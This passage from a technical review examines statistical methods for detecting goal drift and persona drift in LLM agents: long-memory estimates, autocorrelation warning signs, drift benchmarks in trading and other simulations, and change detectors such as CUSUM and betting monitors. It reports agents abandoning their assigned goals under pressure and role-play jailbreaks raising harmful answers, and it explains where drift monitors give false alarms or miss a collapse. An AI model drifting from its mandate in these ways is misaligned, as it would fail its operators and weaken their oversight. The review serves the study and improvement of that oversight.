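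The prompting method affected H the most. Knowing the method removed 19.7% of the uncertainty about H, compared with 4.8% for knowing which model wrote the text. H was also higher in text that Gemini 1.0 Pro rated as worse. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner note that repeating the same text over and over pushes H towards 1. A high H in an agent's output could therefore mean that the agent is stuck in a loop, or only that the harness has started to prompt it differently.

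These estimates are weak evidence of long memory in the strict sense. Four hundred tokens is about a page of text, and the three short-memory influences in the table above would also raise H over that range. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner call their estimates less accurate than the 2024 ones, which used longer texts. They also calculate each H from a whole collection of documents and warn that the method may be unreliable for a single document, but an overseer usually has only one agent's log.

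### Activations in GPT-2

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* applies DFA to the activations of GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019. In each trial the model generated 256 tokens, and the researchers recorded 128 activation channels at every token. They ran DFA1 on each channel with windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens and averaged the slopes. Each of the five conditions had 15 trials.

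| Condition | Average H |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and explanation prompts | 0.721 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | 0.672 |
| Reasoning prompts at temperature 2.5 | 0.691 |
| Reasoning prompts, 12 of 16 attention heads removed in the last four layers | 0.722 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to the weights of the last four layers | 0.717 |

The paper treats slopes above 0.5 as a sign of persistent long-range correlations, but windows this short give a slope of about 0.56 even for independent values. An AR(1) series with φ between 0.2 and 0.3 gives slopes of 0.67 to 0.73, a range that includes every condition in the table. The correlation in such a series falls below 0.01 within four tokens, so long memory isn't needed to explain these results.

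Damaging the model also barely changed H. One reason is that the researchers damaged layers 21 to 24 but recorded from much earlier layers, so the damage could affect the recordings only by changing which tokens the model generated next. The paper acknowledges this and suggests also recording from the damaged layers.

The repetition condition had the lowest H of the five, whereas repetitive text had a high H when Alabdulmohsin and Steiner measured surprisal. The two studies use different models, signals and estimators, so their results don't contradict each other. But an evaluator can't assume that a given kind of failure will move H in the same direction for every signal.

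The researchers combined H with a measure of how much the synchronization between channels varies over time. The combined index differed significantly between reasoning at normal and at high temperature, but not between reasoning and repetition or between intact and damaged models after they corrected for multiple comparisons. This would be a disappointing result for a drift test, because these conditions differ far more than an agent's early and late behavior usually would.

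### Allan deviation of sentence embeddings

*Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* (Dasgupta, 2026) measures how much the meaning of a text changes from one sentence to the next. Dasgupta converted each sentence to an embedding and measured the distance between successive embeddings. Dasgupta then calculated the Allan deviation of these distances for 802 human texts and for 802 texts by each of five models given the same prompts.

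In the table, the implied d is the slope plus 0.5. The last column gives the number of sentences at which the slope changes by more than 15% from its value at short scales.

| Writer | Slope at short scales | Implied d | Break in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.384 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.381 | 0.12 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.412 | 0.09 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.368 | 0.13 | 18 |
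| GigaChat Pro | −0.409 | 0.09 | 13 |
| YandexGPT 3 Pro | −0.466 | 0.03 | 18 |

In a separate set of human texts sorted by genre, the average slope was −0.40 for novels and −0.26 for biomedical papers. Shuffling the sentences of a text brought the slope close to −0.5, as expected if the original order mattered.

The values of d depend on the range of scales used to estimate them. Dasgupta fitted the slope up to a tenth of each text's length, which is 8 sentences for an 80-sentence text. Over scales of 1 to 8, an AR(1) series with φ = 0.2 has a slope of −0.37, so short memory could explain the results for all six writers. The slopes also varied between texts, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.2 within each group, far more than most of the differences between groups.

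Dasgupta argues that the earlier breaks in model-generated text show that models run out of new ideas sooner than people do. The evidence is weak, because the break points have no error bars. A scale of 37 sentences also requires a text of at least 75 sentences, and Dasgupta averaged the long scales over only the texts that were long enough. If the models' texts were shorter, fewer of them would contribute at long scales, and the noisier averages could by themselves produce an earlier break.

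A more basic problem with using this score to measure drift is that it records the size of each change in meaning but not its direction. An agent that moves away from its goal in equal steps would get the same scores as one that moves back and forth around the goal in steps of that size. An evaluator would need to measure the distance from the goal or from the agent's early behavior, and account for changes of topic, which also affect that distance.

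### Long-range correlations in random text

*Fractal Illusions* (Zeng, Cui and Li, 2025) provides a check on all these measurements. Earlier researchers had found long-range correlations in the sentence lengths of novels and suggested that the correlations might reflect an author's style. Zeng and colleagues asked Chinese university students to produce meaningless texts and used DFA2 to estimate H from the texts' sentence lengths. They then shuffled the sentences of each text by computer and repeated the estimate.

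| Text | Sentences | H | H after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel that 20 students punctuated at random | 13,292 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| The same novel with its characters scrambled, also punctuated by 20 students | 7,908 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Random typing by 100 students | 4,116 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| One sentence from each of 40 books, chosen by each of 150 students | 6,061 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The original novel had an H of 0.65, so three of the four meaningless texts appeared to have more long-range correlation than the novel did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such correlations can't be a marker of literary style or a basic feature of human writing.

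The paper describes the sentences chosen from books as a random combination, but their order cannot have been random, because shuffling would then have left H about the same, and the last column shows that it did not. The likely explanation is that each student worked on a separate block of text and had their own habits. One student might have added full stops often and another rarely, which would produce a level shift in sentence length where their blocks met. Each student contributed about 40 sentences to the text made from books. By a rough calculation, if differences between students accounted for a quarter of the variance in sentence length, a single line fitted to the DFA plot would give an H of about 0.8, even though the sentences in different blocks were unrelated.

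Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results for two novels that readers can rearrange fit it. Shuffling the chapters of B. S. Johnson's *The Unfortunates* lowered H only from 0.71 to 0.65, and shuffling the loose pages of Marc Saporta's *Composition No. 1* raised it from 0.56 to 0.64. Shuffling whole chapters or pages preserves the differences between them and any correlation within each one.

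An agent's log can have the same structure. Subtasks, sessions, changes of model and the joining of several runs into one series all divide it into blocks with different average scores. Shuffling the whole log, as Dasgupta did with sentences, would not show whether these differences produce a high H, because it destroys the blocks. The evaluator should instead shuffle the steps within each block and estimate H again. If H stays high, the differences between blocks are enough to explain it.

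### Text from agents that remember only through files

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied agents whose memory was entirely outside the context window. Three agents took turns in cycles and kept no context from one cycle to the next. They could only send messages and write to a shared store. Letters and digits in the store became increasingly corrupted as an entry aged, and the system deleted the entry after about 16 cycles. The agents' only instructions were to be curious, explore and play, and to continue their work. Jones and Hauert ran this setup ten times for 100 cycles, using combinations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash.

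The agents learned to summarize old entries and write them again before they disappeared. Some invented names stayed in use for almost an entire run, several times longer than any single entry could last.

To measure this persistence, Jones and Hauert used recurrence analysis, which identifies moments when a system returns to an earlier state. They cut each run's text into 1,000-character chunks, embedded them and marked the most similar 10% of pairs. They then looked for stretches in which several chunks in a row resembled an earlier series of chunks. At delays of more than 15 cycles, all ten runs had more of this structure than shuffled versions of the same text.

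This is good evidence that an agent's influence on later behavior can outlast both its context and its individual notes, but not that the agent has long memory in the strict sense. If each rewriting preserved a name with the same probability, the name's chance of surviving would fall exponentially with the number of rewritings, which is short memory on a long time scale. Comparison with shuffled text can't distinguish this from long memory, and a gradual change of theme could also produce the result. The analysis also left out delays with fewer than five matching stretches, which may have favored positive results. Jones and Hauert point out that they didn't vary the rate of decay, so they can't say whether it caused the agents to develop these habits.

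### Rising autocorrelation as a warning sign

Some researchers use autocorrelation to predict collapse. When a system approaches a tipping point, the force that returns it to its usual state often weakens, so it recovers more slowly from each disturbance. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. In an AR(1) series, the lag-1 autocorrelation φ rises towards 1 and the variance also rises. If φ goes from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance increases from 2.8 to 10.3 times that of a single shock. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same pattern for a theoretical model of coordination, in which the lag-1 autocorrelation of disagreement approaches 1 as coordination nears breakdown.

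Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for this sign in a simulated community of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and died if their resources ran out. In some communities, about half of the agents had instructions to reject a particular value. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap between each community's stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse, and calculated the correlation between the population's deviations from its mean on successive days.

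| Value rejected | Gap to collapse | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The communities closest to collapse had the highest autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. But this result compares different communities, and the autocorrelations come only from runs that did not collapse. It doesn't show that autocorrelation rises within a run before a collapse, which an overseer would need.

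The values are also hard to interpret. A population that gains or loses few members a day will have a lag-1 autocorrelation near 1 whether or not it is in danger. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) describes the same problem in simulated rumors, where autocorrelation can stay high just because the system is barely changing. The communities also started with between 3 and 33 agents, so growth towards the stable population may have raised the correlations. Finally, the correlations don't follow an AR(1) pattern, so we can't convert the lag-1 values into recovery times. For the communities that rejected tradition, a φ of 0.958 implies a correlation of 0.65 at lag 10, but the measured correlation was already negative by about that lag.

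The evidence from within conversations comes from human ones. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) analyzed 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors and found that the difference between the two speakers' word choices varied more over time in discussions that ended in personal attacks. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen discussion that ended in an attack would show more variation than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 60% of the time. This is far too weak to predict how a single conversation will end. Results from a second set of 1,169 discussions were mixed. Litchiowong's measure of emotional differences also uses each speaker's later messages, so an overseer could not calculate it during a conversation.

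For the trading agent, an evaluator could estimate φ from the drift score in successive stretches of 200 steps. When φ is 0.8, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 between two stretches would be about two standard errors of the difference, so only a large and fairly slow change would stand out. A rise could also have a harmless cause. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that autocorrelation and variance can both increase in a system with no tipping point if the noise acting on it changes over time. The trading agent's score could show both increases because the news had become more repetitive and more dramatic.

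### Collapses without a warning

The choice of score can also hide a real warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyzes a system with a position and a velocity. Depending on the friction, the autocorrelation of the position may already be so close to 1 that a further increase is hard to detect, and that of the velocity may not approach 1 at all. An evaluator who tracks only changes in the drift score could therefore miss a warning that the score's level would have shown.

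Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, go further and argue that a whole class of systems gives no such warning. They study systems that reinforce whatever is already common, such as a language model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own output. In their model, the probability P of each possible output changes according to

new P = (1 − β) · P^α / (sum of P^α over all outputs) + β/N

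where α is the strength of reinforcement, β is the share of fresh variety and N is the number of possible outputs. When α exceeds 1/(1 − β), the outputs suddenly collapse onto one favorite. Truong and Truong say that autocorrelation stays finite up to that point and therefore gives no warning. They also tested the model on a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and found a sudden collapse there too.

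The paper's own formula undermines its claim about warnings. Near the state in which all outputs are equally likely, each update multiplies a small deviation by (1 − β)α. This factor reaches 1 at the threshold, so deviations fade more and more slowly as the threshold approaches. This critical slowing down occurs even though the collapse is a sudden jump, so an observer who recorded small disturbances in the output probabilities should be able to anticipate the collapse. The model also describes retraining over many generations, whereas most agents keep the same weights throughout a run.

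More simply, many of an agent's collapses may come without warning because their cause is abrupt. If compaction removes the emissions mandate from the trading agent's context at step 600, the agent may behave normally until step 599 and start to overspend at step 601. It would have recovered from earlier lapses as quickly as ever, so neither φ nor d would have changed beforehand.

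## How existing evaluations measure drift

Most existing evaluations of drift compare an agent's behavior with a standard, such as its assigned goal. Others record when the agent first fails, or how much its behavior varies between runs. Researchers can use these evaluations to answer questions that they can't answer with an estimate of d, but some of the results have simpler explanations than drift.

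### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues ran their trading simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and gave the agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions. They paired each run under pressure with a baseline run. If an agent put 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

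The researchers set the score to 0 whenever an agent did better than its baseline, then averaged over the 20 seeds. This biases the average upward, because chance differences count only when the agent does worse than its baseline. If pressure had no effect on an agent and the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04 instead of 0. Most reported scores are far larger. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimizing emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximizing profits. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

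The ranking of the models depended on the test. Under pressure to give up profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, much worse than the two smaller models. In another test, agents pursued a temporary goal first and then had to return to their original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 of these runs, even after 64 steps on the temporary goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. A second score, for stocks the agent should have sold but kept, was consistently higher than the score for purchases, so an evaluator who looked only at purchases would have missed much of the drift.

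Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents drift because their instructions are far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence, drift increased with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they imitate patterns in their context, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. If they are right, the number of past actions matters more than the number of tokens, which is a reason to measure an agent's memory in steps.

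### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* used the same simulation with newer models, mostly from 2025, and a score that can recover after a lapse:

drift score = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in aligned stocks − money in misaligned stocks) / total budget

An agent with 60% of its budget in aligned stocks and 40% in misaligned ones scores 0.4. This score is available for each step, but it would still exaggerate memory because it counts stocks the agent already holds. Buying one misaligned stock raises the score until the agent sells it. The researchers also carried the previous score forward in quarters when the agent did not invest.

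GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure alone. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to their goal of maximizing profits, with only minor fluctuations over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

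In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and 10 more after it should have switched back. GPT-5.1 was then the only model that consistently reached a drift score of 0 within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The paper counts this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use their whole budget, including existing holdings. When the researchers left that instruction out of the pressure test, GPT-5-mini also struggled to recover, so the score partly reflects how a model interprets an ambiguous prompt.

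In the pressure test, every model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the result may depend on that run. The effect was also much weaker in a second environment, where agents had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance. The drift score there was the share of possible ranking errors that the agent made, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after the takeover. Qwen3-235B came third in a test of whether models follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it, so obedience to the system prompt doesn't reliably predict resistance to drift.

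The takeover test measures almost directly how a deviation decays, because the evaluator knows when the new agent took over and how far behavior had strayed by then. But ten steps are too few to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

An average over runs can also change gradually even when each run makes a single sharp jump at a different time, as *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out in a study of how coding agents approach a correct repair. If ten trading agents switch completely to the wrong goal, one every three steps, their average drift score rises steadily over 30 steps, although no agent drifted gradually. Such jumps are plausible, because when *Inherited Goal Drift* changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one, and very rarely a mixture.

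### Measuring a persona from answers and activations

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) is an early study of persona instability. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question, and had the model answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that it was in French.

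In a test of 200 conversations between two chatbots, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually followed its own prompt less and the other chatbot's prompt more. The model is very old, but the design is still useful because the test questions were not part of the conversation and did not get harder from round to round.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a model's persona from its activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the activations of the model's default persona, a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical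 discussions about AI.

After a model played a role in the first turn, its position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Keeping activations within a normal range reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by almost 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance.

Lu and colleagues report that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position since the model's last reply. The position could therefore persist from turn to turn just because the user stays on the same subject, in which case a memory estimate would reflect the user's behavior as much as the model's.

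A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the model's position depends only on the latest message, which explains 65% of the position's variance. If the effects of successive messages were uncorrelated, the latest message would explain about a third of the variance in the change in position. If their correlation were 0.55, it would explain about 10%, as observed. But the regressions did not include the model's previous position, so the current position could also depend on that.

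### A mandate that seems to fade

In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's mandate gradually loses influence during a long run. They gave 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a cautious, balanced or aggressive trading persona. Each agent traded for 200 simulated days in a flat market, a crash or a bubble. One version received its instructions only in the system prompt, while another also received a short daily reminder of its mandate.

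In the flat market, the score was the average absolute gap between the share of the portfolio the agent held in cash and an ideal share, which was 100% for the cautious persona, 50% for the balanced one and 20% for the aggressive one. The gap averaged 0.391 without reminders and 0.342 with them. In the crash, agents lost up to 26.2% from their highest value without reminders and up to 22.9% with them, and the difference between the two versions grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the run to the last.

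In a falling market, the gap can widen even if the difference in risk tolerance is fixed. Safder and colleagues argue that a fixed difference would have produced a constant gap, and so take this growth as evidence that the mandate fades. But the maximum loss can only grow as a run continues, and prices in this scenario decline for 80 days before a panic pushes them lower. If the price starts at 100 and one agent always holds slightly more stock than another, its extra loss would grow about 2.5 times between day 50 and the panic, with no change in its behavior.

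The paper attributes the fading to accumulating context. But it defines the agent without reminders as stateless, which means the agent chooses each action using only the system prompt and the current market data. That agent has no accumulating context that could weaken its mandate.

For the cautious persona, the scores mostly reflect a mismatch between the standard and the instructions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, cautious agents without reminders had an average gap of 0.903 in the flat market. Since the gap can't exceed 1, they can have held everything in cash for at most 19 of the 200 days, so they left the all-cash ideal almost at once. Their prompt called for safety and recommended index funds and bonds, but gave no cash target. When a different prompt stated the target, every model the researchers tested scored a perfect 0 for the full 200 days, with or without reminders.

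The effect of reminders also depended on the persona. In the flat market, they brought the cautious agent closer to its ideal in 17 of 18 models but moved the aggressive agent further from its ideal in 16 of 18. The aggressive agent's reminder told it to "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which doesn't help it keep its cash at exactly 20%.

### Time to the first failure

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 agent runs across eight model families. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live after a treatment. The agents' task was a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow and end the run, or wait to receive two at the end. The experiments varied the agent's persona, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself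 before deciding.

Survival analysis estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that an agent eats at a given step if it has waited until then. Bogdanov and colleagues modeled it as

log(hazard / (1 − hazard)) = effect of the step + effects of the conditions

Runs that lasted all 20 steps stay in the data as cases in which the agent had not yet eaten. 17.6% of agents ate early, including 6.2% at the first opportunity. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at any step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, while seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference.

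The timing of failures varied between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and almost constant hazard of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 tended to fail early, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks in hazard. The late peak is the closest to drift, but a plain success rate would not distinguish it from the early one.

The hazard can fall over time even if no run becomes more reliable. Suppose 10% of runs have a 50% chance of failing at each step and the others have a 0.5% chance. The overall hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to 0.7% at the sixth, only because most of the vulnerable runs have already ended.

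It is also doubtful whether eating the marshmallow was a failure. The rules let an agent eat it at any time, and an agent playing a child who craves marshmallows was arguably staying in character. The timing figures conflict too. The paper reports a median failure at about step 17 and an average of 16.5 steps survived. But the 82.4% of runs that lasted all 20 steps already contribute about 16.5 steps to that average, so the other runs would have had to fail almost immediately.

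### Consistency scores and composite indexes

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent behaves the same way when the wording or surroundings of a task change but the task itself does not. They score the consistency of final answers by averaging the similarity between every pair of runs. If the three pairs among three answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

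For trajectories, they compare runs of the original task with runs of a changed version:

difference = similarity within original runs + similarity within changed runs − 2 · similarity between the two groups

If runs have an average similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between groups, the difference score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The score averages 0 if the change has no effect. It depends on how similarity is measured. For example, the runs read-write-read-write and read-read-write-write are identical under a measure of the mix of actions, but under a measure of order, two of the four steps would have to change to make them match. Raj and colleagues' method can also give later steps more weight, to detect runs that diverge near the end. They found that agents that coped well with rephrased instructions were still vulnerable to changes in the task's environment.

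The test for perfect consistency uses the null hypothesis that the average similarity is exactly 1. Since no pair can score above 1, this hypothesis holds only if every pair matches perfectly, in which case the standard error would be 0 and the test statistic undefined. A single mismatch disproves perfect consistency, so the estimated score and its confidence interval are more useful than the test. The method also compares whole runs. To measure drift, an evaluator would have to compare early stretches with late ones across several runs.

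*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025) proposes the Intent Drift Score for conversations in which each step looks correct but the whole gradually departs from what the user wants. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, and its correlation with human ratings is above 0.82. It is also "prefix-monotone", meaning it never falls as the conversation gets longer. This is useful for an alarm, but it prevents the score from showing that an agent has recovered, and any memory estimator applied to the score would indicate high persistence.

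*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduces the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers, the choice and order of tools, agreement between agents, and how often humans intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Because the index averages many measures, a serious problem in one of them can go undetected. If the score for human intervention went from perfect to the worst possible, the index would fall by less than 0.07.

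Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and reduced task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect Rath's assumptions about how agents drift and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. The paper also presents more frequent human intervention as a consequence of drift, although intervention is part of the index that defines drift.

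### Two runs with the same average

Suppose two trading agents each run for 1,000 steps. The numbers below are their average drift scores for each block of 100 steps, and a higher score is worse.

- Declining agent: 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24
- Wandering agent: 0.16, 0.22, 0.18, 0.10, 0.06, 0.08, 0.14, 0.20, 0.24, 0.12

Both lists contain the same ten numbers, so both runs average 0.15. The first agent moves steadily away from its mandate, while the second has almost no overall trend.

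Any score that averages over the whole run is the same for the declining agent and the wandering agent. This includes the average gap in *FinPersona-Bench* and, if the budget is the same at every step, the final pooled score from Arike and colleagues. Arike and colleagues also plot their score as the run progresses, and this plot separates the two agents. The pooled score climbs from 0.06 to 0.15 for the declining agent, only half the true rise, and ends close to where it started for the wandering agent.

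*Inherited Goal Drift* scores each step, which shows the full rise. Looking only at the end of a run can mislead, because the result depends on when the run stops. Over the last 100 steps, the declining agent scores 0.24 and the wandering agent 0.12, but if both runs had stopped at step 900, the wandering agent would have looked slightly worse. Comparing the first and last quarters is safer here. The declining agent's score rises by 0.15, and the wandering agent's barely changes.

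In survival analysis, if failure means averaging at least 0.20 over a block, the wandering agent fails in the second block and the declining agent only in the eighth. That order may be right if a single bad stretch is unacceptable, but it is wrong for identifying which agent is drifting. A rule like Rath's, which requires three bad blocks in a row, does identify the drifting agent. With a threshold of 0.18, it raises an alarm for the declining agent at step 900 and none for the wandering one. A score that records the worst block so far, and so can never fall, ends at 0.24 for both.

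If two agents made the same trades in different orders, the methods of Raj and colleagues would detect no difference in the mix of actions. A measure of order would detect a difference, but would not show which agent had declined.

A long-memory estimate from the raw scores can't separate the two runs either. If individual scores vary independently around the block averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, log-periodogram regression with the 31 lowest frequencies gives an average d of about 0.43 for both agents. If the evaluator subtracts the best-fitting straight line and estimates d again, it falls to about 0 for the declining agent but hardly changes for the wandering agent.

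The declining agent's average scores in the two halves of its run differ by 0.10, which is about eight standard errors if the scores are independent but fewer than two if d = 0.3. None of the drift evaluations above corrects for memory within a run. The correction matters less for those that average over many independent runs, because the spread between runs already reflects each run's memory.

### Which questions each measure can answer

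| Measure | Reference standard | Shows direction of change? | Works on one run? | Shows when drift began? | Separates drift from harder tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled goal drift (Arike and colleagues) | Baseline run | Only away from the goal | Needs a paired baseline | Roughly, with a delay | Partly, through the baseline |
| Goal drift per step (*Inherited Goal Drift*) | Assigned goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
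| Repeated test questions (Li and colleagues) | Rule for each instruction | Yes | Too noisy | To the round, on average | Yes |
| Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Default persona | Yes, along one axis | Yes | To the turn | No |
| Average cash gap (Safder and colleagues) | Ideal cash share | Only towards or away from the ideal | Yes | Only if split by period | Partly, within the same market |
| Survival analysis (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Definition of failure | Only the first failure | No | Time of first failure | Yes, each step offers the same choice |
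| Intent Drift Score | User's intent | Only away from the intent | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Consistency tests (Raj and colleagues) | Runs of the original task | No | No | No | Partly, by changing one thing at a time |
| Agent Stability Index (Rath) | First 20 interactions | Less stable, not necessarily worse | Yes | To within a few windows | No |
| Long-memory estimate of d | None | No | Yes, if long enough | No | No |

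The main advantage of d is that an evaluator could estimate it from a series of scores alone, such as embedding distances, without deciding which behavior is correct.

No statistic in the table can by itself distinguish drift from the effect of harder tasks. The evaluations that can distinguish them repeat the same kind of question or choice, or run a comparison under the same conditions. An evaluator could add test questions like those of Li and colleagues to a long agent run, score the answers, and estimate d from the series of scores. Changes in the agent's work would then affect the series only through what they leave in its context.

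Most of these evaluations are too short for a useful estimate of d. The conversations last 8 to 15 turns, the marshmallow test 20 steps and the goal-drift tests at most about 75. *FinPersona-Bench* comes closest, with 200 daily values per run and 800 in some extra runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But if its agents keep no record of earlier days, any memory in those series would have to come from the market or the portfolio.

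## Change detectors and what long memory does to them

An evaluator can look for drift without estimating memory by using a change detector, a rule that raises an alarm when the drift scores seem to have changed. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that overseers should monitor deployed language models this way. Most detectors combine the scores so far into one number and raise the alarm when it crosses a threshold. A lower threshold detects real changes sooner but produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much the number varies when the agent hasn't changed, which depends on the memory of the scores.

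### CUSUM

The classic detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The evaluator first standardizes each score by subtracting the mean of a reference period and dividing by its standard deviation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, give the update rule as

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k), starting from W(0) = 0

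Z(t) is the standardized score, and k is the slack, which the rule subtracts at every step so that small excesses don't build up. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4, and the trading agent produces the scores below.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
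| W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The alarm sounds at step 11, although no single score is more than 2.1 standard deviations above the reference mean. To estimate when the change began, the evaluator goes back to the last step at which W was 0. That was step 6, so the change probably began at step 7.

The next table shows the trade-off between false alarms and delay for k = 0.5. It uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

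| Threshold h | Average steps to a false alarm | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

With h = 5, a 1,000-step run in which nothing changes has about a two-in-three chance of a false alarm. With h = 8, the chance is about 5%, and the detector still catches a large shift within 16 steps on average.

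These figures are wrong when the scores have memory, because high scores then come in clusters, which push W up even when the mean is constant. Even short memory can have a large effect. If the scores follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.43, the average time to a false alarm at h = 8 is, by a rough calculation, a few hundred steps instead of the 19,000 expected for independent scores.

### Monitors that place bets

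A common way to monitor a score is to rerun an ordinary significance test on the most recent values whenever a new one arrives. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that, at a 5% significance level, this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed, because each repetition added another chance of a false alarm.

Newer monitors avoid this problem by treating detection as a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and bets at each step that the score will be above its normal mean. Suppose the trading agent normally spends 10% of each step's budget against its mandate. The monitor could multiply its wealth at each step by

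1 + 2 · (share spent against the mandate − 0.1)

A share of 0.3 raises the monitor's wealth by 40%, and a share of 0 lowers it by 20%. If the mean is 0.1 whatever happened before, the bets are fair and the monitor's wealth doesn't grow on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the overseer looks. If the share rose to 0.3 and stayed there, the wealth would pass 20 after nine steps. The scores don't need to follow a normal distribution, but they must lie within known limits.

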